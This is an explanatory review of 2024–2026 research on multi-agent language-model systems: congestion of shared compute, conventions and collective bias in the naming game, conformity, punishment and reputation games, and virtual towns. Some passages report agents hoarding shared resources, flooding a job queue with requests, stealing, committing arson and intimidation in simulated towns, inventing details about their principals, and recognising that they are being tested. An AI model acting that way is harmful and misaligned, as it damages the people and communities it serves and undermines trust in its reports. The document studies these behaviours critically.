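Computing power can get congested in the same way as roads. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server with a capacity of 20 teraflops, or 20 trillion operations per second. The agents served users with images, text, video, code and speech, and each did its job better with more computing power. In every round, an agent could request between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total came to more than 20, the server cut everyone back:

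$$\text{amount received} = \text{request} \times \left(\frac{20}{\text{total requests}}\right)^2$$

If all five agents request 4, each gets 4, but if all five request 8, each gets only 8 × (20/40)² = 2, and half the server's capacity is wasted. Yet the incentives are the same as with Braess's shortcut, and an agent that cares only about its own share should request 8 whatever the others do. If the others request 4 each, for example, it gets 8 × (20/24)² ≈ 5.6 instead of 4.

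Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. One told agents to put their own task first and avoiding overload second, another reversed this order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. Overload was worst with the first prompt, but it occurred with all three, even though agents received a report on the cutbacks after each round. Some agents kept their requests high and counted on the others to reduce theirs.

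The incentives roughly predict this result under the first prompt. Overload under the second prompt is harder to explain by incentives, since an agent whose main goal was to avoid overload could have requested 4 or less. It looks more like poor coordination among agents given the same priority. The experiment was small, though, with five rounds per run and three repetitions.

More capable agents don't necessarily do better. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. When there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, populations that combined different language models with trial-and-error learning overloaded the resource more often than a population that decided by coin flip. When there was more room, the learning populations almost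 never overloaded it, and the coin-flippers did so more often.

This is weaker evidence about capable agents than the title suggests. The models were small and old, with at most 410 million parameters, and they only predicted the next number in a list of recent demand. Other code turned their predictions into decisions. The coin-flippers also had an advantage, because Johnson set their chance of trying to use the resource equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, two figures that the other agents didn't know. The rules also gave agents a point for staying away when the resource was overloaded. With room for only one agent, it was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet some agents "won" 84% of the time. Most of those wins must have come from staying away, which wouldn't help a driver whose car needs to charge.

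Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with commercial models and told them both figures. With four agents and room for two, a group of models that included GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models. If each agent had decided by tossing a fair coin, the expected rate would have been 31.25%.

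Mori and Johnson suggest that stronger models reason alike from the same history and therefore move together. But they acknowledge that their runs also differed in other ways, including the agents' assigned personalities. In groups of three with room for one, cautious agents caused an overload in 25% of rounds and optimistic agents in 89%. The optimists' moves were hardly correlated from round to round, but they tried too often. The failure may therefore be due more to the prompts than to the models' intelligence.

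Similarity between agents probably makes congestion worse in some settings. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 copies of one model started work at the same time on a shared programming project. Eighteen of them gave their first branch of the code exactly the same name. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

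Different agents could easily have reached the same result, although the researchers present it as a danger of agents that all act alike. Once one agent asks 30 times a second, another that asks once a minute will rarely find a free slot. The ratio also doesn't show how many jobs the system would have accepted if the agents had waited longer between requests. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on good practice, and expects the forum's success to depend on the agents' prompts and on the underlying model's tendency to collaborate.

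## How do AI agents settle on a convention?

Agents that share a queue could avoid jamming it if they all followed the same rule about when to ask for a slot. Such a rule can form without a forum or a proposal if each agent repeats what has worked in its own past dealings. But it may not be the rule that best serves the humans they work for.

### Why a worse convention can win

Economists worked out much of the theory in the early 1990s. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, modelled people who repeatedly play a coordination game with different partners. Each player has incomplete information about what others have done, chooses the best reply to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. The players need no common knowledge, which David Lewis had made part of his definition of convention. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied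 a similar process in which successful strategies spread while random changes keep disturbing the population. Any of several conventions could last forever if nobody made mistakes, but when mistakes are rare, the population typically spends almost all its time at the convention that is hardest to upset.

Suppose agents from many firms deal with each other in pairs. Each time, an agent can either work on a shared database (A) or keep its own records (B). If both work on the database, each gets 4 points, but an agent that works on it alone gets nothing. An agent that keeps its own records gets 3 points whatever the other does.

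| | Other agent chooses A | Other agent chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent chooses A** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent chooses B** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If a share p of the other agents choose A, choosing A earns 4p on average, which is more than 3 only if p is above 75%.

Suppose that in every round, each of 20 agents makes the choice that would have done best against the others' previous choices, except that it has a 1% chance of picking the wrong option. If everyone is at A, five mistakes in the same round are enough to move everyone to B. Moving everyone from B back to A takes 16. The switch from A to B should happen about once in 730,000 rounds, and the switch back about once in 2 × 10²⁸. In the long run, the population will almost always be at B, although every principal would be better off at A.

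The long-run outcome can take a very long time to arrive. With 200 agents, even the move from A to B takes 50 simultaneous mistakes, so whichever convention forms first will probably stay. But B has the advantage at the start too. If the agents first choose at random, only about half choose A, and everyone's best next choice is B.

The principals in this example have no conflict with each other. As with the dinner booking, competent agents could talk first and agree on A, and in some models with communication the players do reach the better convention. The prediction also depends on what kinds of mistakes agents make. If they err much more often at B than at A, the population can end up at A. This matters for language models because how readily they abandon a convention depends on which one it is.

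### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested language models in the "naming game", which researchers had already studied with equations and human volunteers. At each step, a program picked two of 24 agents at random. Each agent chose one of the same ten letters as a name without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each then learned its partner's choice.

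Each agent's prompt contained the rules, a record of its last five interactions and the goal of collecting as many points as possible. The prompt described a two-player game and didn't mention a population, so the agents weren't told to get the whole group to agree. The letters appeared in a new random order each time so that agents couldn't agree just by choosing the first one.

All the agents in a population ran the same model, which was Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four are old by now. In the first few rounds the agents usually failed to match, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter took over, and with every model except Llama 2, the whole population was using it by round 15. Populations of 200 took about as many rounds, and agents also reached agreement when they could choose from all 26 letters.

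### A preference that first choices don't reveal

Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, even though the letters were interchangeable, and the favourites differed between models. In one case, where Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A because a single agent with no memory already preferred A by a wide margin.

The skew also appeared when agents' first choices were evenly split. Ashery and colleagues ran a version with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically indistinguishable from half. Yet the population settled on M in all 40 runs. This is a collective bias, a preference that a population shows but its members don't show when tested alone.

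The agents came to favour M because of how they responded to experience. After a match, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. These habits hardly favour either letter, and the agents' second choices were still split about evenly between M and Q. The preference for M appeared in the third choice, among agents that had failed twice. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q first and then M, also failing both times, went back to Q only 45% of the time. This raised M's overall share of third choices to about 56%. Agents then met M more often, succeeded with it more often and repeated it.

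The agents were unbiased only in their first choice. A researcher could find the same preference in a single agent by giving it an invented history of two failures. In a population, interactions between agents produce these histories, and the effect repeats until one letter becomes the convention. This makes collective bias easier to explain, but a developer who tests only an agent's first choice would still miss it.

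Fine-tuning for chat doesn't seem to cause the bias. The base version of Llama 3.1, given two random strings as names, already chose one of them 63% of the time by the second interaction. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the evidence of a collective bias between Q and M is weak. M won 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

### How many holdouts does it take to change a convention?

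Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly an established convention holds. They started populations in which every agent remembered only successful matches on one letter, and then made some agents always use the other letter. With enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched. The table shows how many it took.

| Model | First choices for M | Runs won by M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
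| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranges from zero to 67%. In similar experiments with people, it was about 25%. Llama 3.1 populations that began in complete agreement on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. A convention can therefore be very fragile if the model tends to favor another option, even though no agent gains by being the only one to abandon the convention. The figures for Llama 3 are the least certain because they come from three runs with a shorter memory.

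The variation extends beyond these four models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a naming game run on twelve models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Ten of them formed conventions. Two tipped when committed agents made up 20% of the population, five needed 30% or more, and two never tipped even at 40%. None had a threshold in the range of 21 to 25% found with people. A general threshold would therefore be an unreliable guide to how many compromised agents a market could tolerate.

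### Why the same word always wins in a large group

A population of 24 is small compared with the number of agents that might use a popular payment service. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined what happens as the group grows. They kept the same payoffs and memory of five interactions, and had agents choose between two words. They used eleven word pairs, most socially sensitive, such as "man" and "woman", and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (from the Qwen family).

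Flint and colleagues used simulated agents because running thousands of language-model agents many times would have been very expensive. With two words and at most five remembered interactions, an agent's memory can take only 1,365 forms, so they gave each model every possible memory and recorded how likely it was to produce each word. The simulated agents then chose their words according to these probabilities. The populations behind the main results, including all the very large ones, consisted of simulated agents. Where the researchers compared the simulations with direct runs of the models, the results agreed closely.

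They found that interaction can do three things to a preference:

- It can amplify one. Suppose agents pick a word 51% of the time and whichever word has an early majority wins. By my arithmetic, the favoured word would win about 54% of the time among 25 agents, and 98% of the time among 10,001.
- It can create one. GPT-4o agents without a memory were neutral between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African". As with Q and M, the preference lies in how agents respond to what they remember.
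- It can reverse one. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Here the first choice leans one way and the responses to later experience lean the other way.

The usual mathematical version of the naming game, in which an agent's bias doesn't depend on its memory, produces only amplification.

A few lucky matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but as the group grows, luck averages out and the model's tendencies determine the result. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won about 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and essentially always with a thousand. Above a certain size, every population with the same model and word pair that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size was two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", and about ten thousand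 simulated agents for Qwen with "Black" and "White". A few combinations of model and word pair behaved differently, such as large Llama populations, which could fail to agree between "old" and "young".

Flint and colleagues also derived equations for an infinitely large population. In some cases, the losing word would be stable if everyone already used it, but a large population that starts with empty memories never converges on it. This resembles the choice between the database and separate records, where B also wins from most starting points. But B wins because of its payoffs, whereas the two words in the naming game have equal payoffs.

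A large population of agents may always arrive at the same word, but which word depends on the model. Populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly identical first preferences. Replacing an agent with another copy of the same model would therefore preserve the pattern, but replacing it with a rival company's model might not. The experiment didn't include mixed populations, so it doesn't show which word agents would settle on if principals used all four models.

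### Following the majority without a reward

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave the agents no points. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from cats versus dogs to positions on immigration. The main experiments used populations of 50 agents. At each step, a program picked one agent, showed it a list of the other agents' current opinions and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own last answer.

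Call the two opinions A and B, and let m be the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B. For almost all models and opinions, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed one formula:

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{2}\left\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right\}$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their built-in preference for A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with each other and with an external field.

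Take β = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time, so the group moves towards A until almost everyone supports it. But if 95% of the others support B, an agent chooses A only 6% of the time. A group that starts there settles with about 94% supporting B and can stay that way for a very long time, although every member leans towards A. The group can get stuck like this if β is above 1 and h is smaller than

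$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. If h were 0.3, the majority for B would fall apart.

In populations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the starting split of opinion affected the outcome on some issues but not others. The populations always ended up supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels. When they started evenly split on gender, they consistently came to support self-identification over classification by biological sex. But when 90% of the agents started out supporting classification by biological sex, almost every population stayed with it. By the formula, Gemma populations could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a small GPT-5 model.

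Agents that join a population temporarily can change what it supports even after they leave. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological classification to a population of 50 Gemma agents, the majority position changed and did not change back after the 35 had left. On renewable energy, even 225 agents with a fixed position had no lasting effect. Explaining what a population supports may therefore require knowing who used to belong to it, as well as what its current members prefer.

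The paper calls the trapped state "misaligned", which is a stronger word than the experiment justifies. Its standard is the opinion that the same population reaches from an even start, which need not be correct or what any principal wants. The agents also had no principal and nothing to go on except other agents' opinions, so following the majority may have been reasonable.

Agents conform less when they have better grounds for an answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the six models that were most reliable on a set of tasks followed a mistaken group 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments. Models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest. Choosing a convention may be more like the hard tasks, since what others do is often the only evidence about which one to follow.

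Agents sometimes conform to a view they privately oppose. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes group conversations in which 80% of the agents privately opposed an idea. Three of the eight models conformed more than 83% of the time, even after the researchers removed the instruction to fit in and the statement that others seemed supportive. When asked privately, agents underestimated the opposition by 14 to 38 percentage points. This resembles the unpopular norms that Bicchieri described. If faithful agents behaved this way, they could agree to something that most of their principals reject.

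### Did the experimenters build in the result?

Anagnou and Salge object that the naming game's results follow largely from the payoffs. Experimenters rewarded agents for choosing the same name, and theorists had long known that such rewards produce conventions. Outside the laboratory, a firm might tell its purchasing agent to get a good deal, while the agent's training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a numerical payoff, so one can't predict the likely convention from payoffs alone.

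Because the agents were rewarded for matching, it's not surprising that they agreed. But the payoffs were the same for Q and M, so they can't explain why M won all 40 runs, or why a word wins more reliably in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues also found strong conformity without any payoffs. And a faithful agent by definition gets its goals from someone else, so giving agents a goal is less artificial here than it would be in a study of what they want. The more serious doubt is whether real instructions would reward matching so clearly.

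Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise a different problem. The models may be reproducing a known result from descriptions of such experiments in their training data. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game in which a player should repeat a successful choice.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this strategy works for two players but not for a population. Different pairs first succeed with different letters, so if everyone stuck to their first success, the group would stay divided. Every model they asked interpreted the prompt as a two-player game. Knowing the game also wouldn't lead a population to abandon Q after everyone had settled on it. The dispute matters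 most to researchers who want to use language models as stand-ins for people. It matters less for real markets, where agents that agree because they were trained on the same papers still share a convention.

Bin Tareaf found a more ordinary way to overestimate the role of interaction. In the first version of that naming game, every agent saw ten names in the same order. With five models, all of the first twenty interactions were already matches on the first name in the list, so the agents had nothing to work out. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the same models still settled on the same name, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of about 50. They apparently shared a preference for the name and also needed some adjustment to each other. (Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the beginning.)

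Bin Tareaf also reports that conventions still formed overall when agents were rewarded for mismatching. If agents keep matching when it loses them points, their payoffs can't be the main cause, and they aren't serving their principals very well. But small changes to a prompt could have a large effect. One model formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's persona in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table.

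## Do AI agents create norms and institutions that they enforce?

Agents that try to match a partner's letter don't need anyone to enforce the convention, because an agent that ignores it immediately loses points. In the house swap, however, each academic gains by leaving a mess, so a norm of tidiness lasts only if people do something about those who break it.

### Why punishment can keep almost any rule in place

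Suppose seven students sit a test. Cheating adds 30 points to a student's score. Any student can punish another, which takes 90 points from the target and 20 from the punisher. If a cheater has more than a one-in-three chance of being punished, cheating lowers their score on average.

The same payoffs would also support a rule that requires cheating. If the others punish honesty, an honest student forgoes the 30 points from cheating and loses another 90. In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other effects. Which behaviour takes hold depends on historical accident, as Anagnou and Salge explain, so similar groups can end up enforcing different customs. In theory, agents could enforce a rule that helps none of their principals, and each faithful agent would comply to spare its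 own principal the penalty.

But a student who punishes a cheat loses 20 points, so one who stays honest and leaves the punishing to others does better. If everyone reasons this way, cheating becomes worthwhile again. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a possible remedy he called a metanorm, under which members also punish anyone who fails to punish a cheat. This gives students a reason to punish cheats if failing to do so would save them 20 points but probably lose them 90.

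### Agents that punished the punishers

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) had seven agents, all running an early 2024 version of GPT-4, play this game. After each test the agents saw who had cheated and took turns to speak. A speaker could either name the next speaker or punish someone. The prompt gave each agent a boldness level and a vengefulness level, both out of seven.

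Agents punished most in groups that were both bold and vengeful, which roughly matches their prompts. How they used punishment varied more. In two of the ten runs with such groups, nobody punished anyone. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheat and a second cheat retaliated. In two more, almost everyone cheated, and others punished the agents that had punished cheating, judging that those agents had disrupted order.

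Horiguchi and colleagues describe this last pattern as a kind of metanorm that emerged from discussion. Like Axelrod's metanorm, it is a rule about punishing, but it has the opposite effect because it protects cheats. The runs they describe therefore don't support the claim in their abstract that agents formed a norm of punishing those who let cheating pass, and fit Boyd and Richerson's result better.

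It isn't clear that the cheating did any harm. In the payoffs that Horiguchi and colleagues list, cheating takes nothing from anyone else. Seven agents that all cheat and leave each other alone average 80 points, compared with 50 if they are all honest, so principals who wanted high scores might have approved of the cheating.

In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote short personalities for the agents, and the personalities of the highest scorers spread over 40 generations. Cheats soon disappeared in two of five trials, but in another a large share of agents continued to cheat. One would expect a norm to produce different outcomes under similar conditions, but the trials also began with different personalities, and Horiguchi and colleagues note that the outcome depends on these.

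### Withholding help from the ungenerous

Refusing to help someone is a milder sanction than taking points away, and the punisher loses nothing directly by refusing. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this kind of sanction with the donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in pairs, alternating between donor and recipient. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. No two agents meet twice, so a generous donor can get something back only from a different agent. Each agent would finish with 10 units if nobody ever gave anything, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gave everything.

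Before deciding, a donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. At the end of the game, the richer half of the agents survives. Six new agents join and write their own strategies after reading the survivors'. The process runs for ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models, which are now about two years old. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three runs and failed to develop in two. Agents in the successful runs gave away an average of 50 to 54% of their units in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47% in the failed runs, so cooperation may need a minimum level of initial giving to develop. With GPT-4o, final resources declined over the generations in all five runs. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved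 for a while and then declined sharply.

Some of this looks like enforcement. One Claude agent in the tenth generation started by giving 62%, and gave less to recipients that had given under 24% in their last turn. Cooperation among Claude agents was also weaker when donors saw only one step of history. With one step, a donor can tell that a recipient was stingy, but not whether it was refusing to help a miser. The distinction matters because in the standard theory, where reputations are either good or bad, cooperation is stable only under norms that let an agent refuse to help misers without getting a bad reputation. Vallinder and Hughes also offer a simpler explanation, that donors who see a longer history just know more about how generous the population is.

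Generosity could have risen without enforcement. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often wrote less generous ones. If a model tends to revise strategies in one direction, donations will drift that way whichever agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged this possibility. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) controls for it in a different game with a neutral condition, in which agents pass on strategies without selection. Adding the same control to the donor game would help to separate the effects of enforcement from drift.

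In another version, donors could give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did so in 14.29% of encounters and ended up with far fewer units. GPT-4o agents did so in 1.65%, with little effect. Claude agents scored somewhat higher than without the option, yet used it in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times in 7,200 if that figure covers all five runs. The threat of punishment may have been enough to raise their scores, but the five runs varied widely, so the improvement may also have been luck.

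### Later evidence on punishment and reputation

More recent models don't necessarily judge each other in a way that would sustain cooperation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) describes a three-player version of the problem in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated other players' actions. By default, both models approved of cooperating and disapproved of defecting in almost every case, whatever the other players' reputations. They would therefore tend to disapprove of an agent that refused to help a known free rider. Theorists call this rule image scoring. It is unstable because agents that help everyone do just as well as those that follow the rule, and once these unconditional helpers are common, free riders can spread.

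AI agents can also punish the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a public goods game, in which each agent decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits the whole group. When agents could pay to punish each other, contributions fell slightly, and agents punished high contributors more than low contributors. People also punish high contributors, often because free riders take revenge on those who punished them. But the agents hardly retaliated. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 for models of every size. These results may be less reliable because the agents answered in free text, which a program had to convert into numbers.

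An agent that seems to have learned a local rule may only be copying other agents' behavior. In *Reading the Room* (2026), models saw other agents follow a norm that governed access, but also saw them display pointless quirks. The models copied both, and they didn't become more selective when copying the quirks put them at a disadvantage. In that condition, the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, lost more than half of its task performance and more than half of its compliance with the real norm. An agent that can't distinguish norms from quirks will have trouble enforcing the norms.

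### Artificial villages

Games with two or three possible moves leave agents little room to invent institutions. Some companies have instead built virtual worlds where agents can talk, work and make laws. In October 2024 the AI company Altera published Project Sid, which put 30 agents in a village in the video game Minecraft and gave them all the same instruction, to survive and build up the village together. According to *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the agents took on 15 kinds of work within 20 minutes, including farming, mining and guarding.

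When the researchers removed the agents' ability to recognise each other's goals, the division of labour became unstable. Agents did increasingly similar work, and a farmer might leave to mine. So the roles depended on interaction between agents. They also depended on the experimenters' instructions. Villages told to strengthen their defences produced scouts and strategists, while those told to develop the arts produced curators. A role becomes a norm only if others react when someone abandons it. Farmers who keep farming because someone else is already mining are dividing up the work sensibly, which doesn't require a norm.

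Emergence AI, a company in New York, gave its agents more opportunity to break rules. In May 2026 it published results from five virtual towns with ten agents each, which ran for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Huxiu's *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭* (2026) reports that every town started with the same five-article constitution, whose prohibitions included violence, theft, arson and deception. But the agents had tools for stealing, hitting other agents and burning down buildings. They needed credits to replenish their energy, and died if it ran out. Any new law needed 70% of the vote.

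| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within a week) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all died within about four days) |
| All four models | 352 | 3 |

We can learn little about enforcement from these results. Agents in Claude's town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, but 98% of the votes were in favour, which Emergence's researchers compared to a rubber stamp. There were also no crimes to punish. heise's *Research simulation* reports that the Grok agents also passed laws, but that nobody obeyed them. The two towns started with the same constitution, so the written rules can't explain the difference. The models' training seems a more likely cause, but Emergence ran each town only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

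Fortune (2026) quotes the creators as writing that agents "do not simply follow static rules mechanically" over long periods. The mixed town offers some support, since Claude agents there did steal and intimidate. One twice stole credits from an arsonist who had destroyed its home and who also set fire to the public library. Huxiu quotes Emergence's researchers as saying that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. That is possible, but the agent may simply have been retaliating or trying to survive.

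The clearest case of agents enforcing a rule also comes from the mixed town. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, had burned down public buildings, and other residents proposed a bill to expel them both. It passed by four votes to one. Mira voted for it, and without her vote the bill would have had three of five votes, short of the 70% it needed. The agents chose the targets and drafted the bill, but the designers had supplied the constitution, the voting rule and the power to expel. Such cases show agents operating an institution more than creating one. The expulsion is also an odd example of a community disciplining its members, because one of the offenders cast the decisive vote.

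### A village where every agent had a principal

None of these virtual agents worked for anybody, but the agents at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, worked for residents who would meet each other at dinner. From 30 May to 27 June 2026, each resident could claim a personal agent that helped them choose events and meet people, and 239 agents took part.

Before the village at Edge Esmeralda (2026) opened, its organisers predicted that agents would form norms within the first week, for instance about how to introduce themselves, negotiate over schedules and give credit. They expected these norms to stay local rather than spread to the whole village. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the organisers' later account, reports that a resident called Oshyan built a forum where agents wrote 469 public posts and worked on a "living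 constitution". Huxiu describes this charter as spontaneous, which is more than the organisers claim. They report that agents worked on it, but not that the agents adopted it or penalised anyone for breaking it, so their account doesn't show that it became an institution.

Huxiu also reports that on 18 June an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging the forum agents' discussions as content and earning money from them. Other agents objected that this would turn community conversation into a production line, and PoolParty argued back for several rounds. This could be how a norm against selling conversations begins. But Anagnou and Salge warn that language-model agents may apologise or promise to change without changing what they do, so researchers should measure norms by what agents do. It would also help to know whether the posts in this dispute came from separate agents, because five days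 earlier two apparently different agents had replied in the same discussion from one account, according to the posting records.

People wrote the clearest rules for how agents should deal with each other. In one service, agents negotiated over whether to introduce their principals to each other, and about twenty residents wrote policies for how their agents should negotiate. Residents also created 82 AI representatives, which divided $10,000 among community projects. Each representative estimated how much value a project would gain from different amounts of money, and a program combined the estimates. The principals helped write their representatives' values but didn't confirm the final allocation.

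Agents also used up a shared supply of credits. Cosmos Institute presents this as evidence that agents can each serve their own user and still cause problems for the community. Each principal had an interest in a norm of restraint, but if one formed, it didn't prevent the shortage. Some agents also invented details about their principals, but that is an ordinary error by a single agent.

### When agents recognise the experiment

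Even where agents appear to follow a norm, the experimenters may have introduced it through their instructions. The most extensive check so far is *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which in its September 2026 version covers 576 simulations from 350 papers. Six recent models that were given the simulations' instructions correctly identified what the researchers were studying in 65.2% of cases, and classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents too strongly. The audit also checked whether agents varied, interacted and had memory, and whether the simulations were compared with real human data. Only 14 simulations met all six standards.

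The steering figure is uncertain because it relies on models' judgements, which varied widely. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27%. The models' judgements matched those of human experts only moderately in a sample that both checked. For example, some models classified any assigned personality as excessive control, while the experts considered personalities necessary for a varied population.

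The audit also repeated five experiments with stricter designs. In one, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias when they read fake news. Without that instruction, the share who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents tended to arrange their friendships as a well-known sociological theory predicts, but did so much less often when they had to work out from conversation who was friends with whom. Agents were also less inclined to follow a majority when they had to infer others' opinions from a discussion instead of reading a tally. This matters for De Marzo and colleagues' conformity results because their agents read a list of opinions. Another finding, that a few agents in a growing network come to have many more friends than the rest, held up.

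None of the five concerned norms, so these reruns don't refute the donor game or the metanorm study. But both are open to the same criticism. Vallinder and Hughes told agents to maximise their units and said that the best-performing half would survive, and Horiguchi and colleagues assigned vengefulness directly. Models also recognise this kind of experiment easily. The purpose stayed hidden from most of the models in only 29% of the audit's studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust, compared with 88% of open-ended societies like Emergence's towns. Steering was the more common problem in those societies.

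As with the naming game, a model's recognition of the game is a smaller problem for predicting AI agents than for learning about human societies, which is the audit's main focus. But a purchasing agent negotiating with a supplier won't see its situation labelled as a game, so it may behave differently from the same model in a donor game.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

People can also produce behaviour that looks as if it came from agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted worldwide attention in early 2026. *Position* (2026) lists systems of government, token economies and a religion among the things that tens of thousands of agents there had reportedly created, but warns against reading too much into such demonstrations.

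As *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains, anyone with an access key could post in the name of a registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from accounts that people used for marketing, or showed posts that had never appeared on the site. Those screenshots had mostly fed headlines about AI consciousness, so his work doesn't show that every reported institution was fake. But an analysis of the site's first three days concluded that one couldn't reliably tell human writing from AI writing there. More data won't necessarily solve this, because a record of what an account posted doesn't show who wrote it. That limit applies to the large collections from the site listed in *The Moltbook Files* (2026), including one that covers 148,000 agents.

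### Enforced rules and inherited habits

Agents in a peaceful town may follow a rule that only people ever enforced, because their model learned it from text about human communities that rewarded and punished the behaviour. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity. The absence of crime in Claude's town is probably an example, perhaps strengthened by later training that rewarded good behaviour. The drafting of a constitution on a forum could be another, since the training data contain many constitutions and arguments about them.

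The donor game is better evidence of a rule that agents uphold themselves, because stingy agents received less from others and cooperation weakened when donors knew less about the past. But the experimenters supplied the goal, and drift in how Claude rewrites strategies could explain part of the rise in cooperation. Agents did sanction other agents when they punished punishers in Horiguchi and colleagues' study and when they expelled Flora and Mira. These cases come from two runs and one vote, which is too little evidence to show that the agents were enforcing a lasting rule.

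Inherited habits can still become enforced rules. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in a simulated meeting after hearing others argue for the opposite option. Five of the six models conformed more when their vote had social consequences, such as being public or counting in a performance review. If agents respond to how others might react, other agents can enforce a rule through their reactions.

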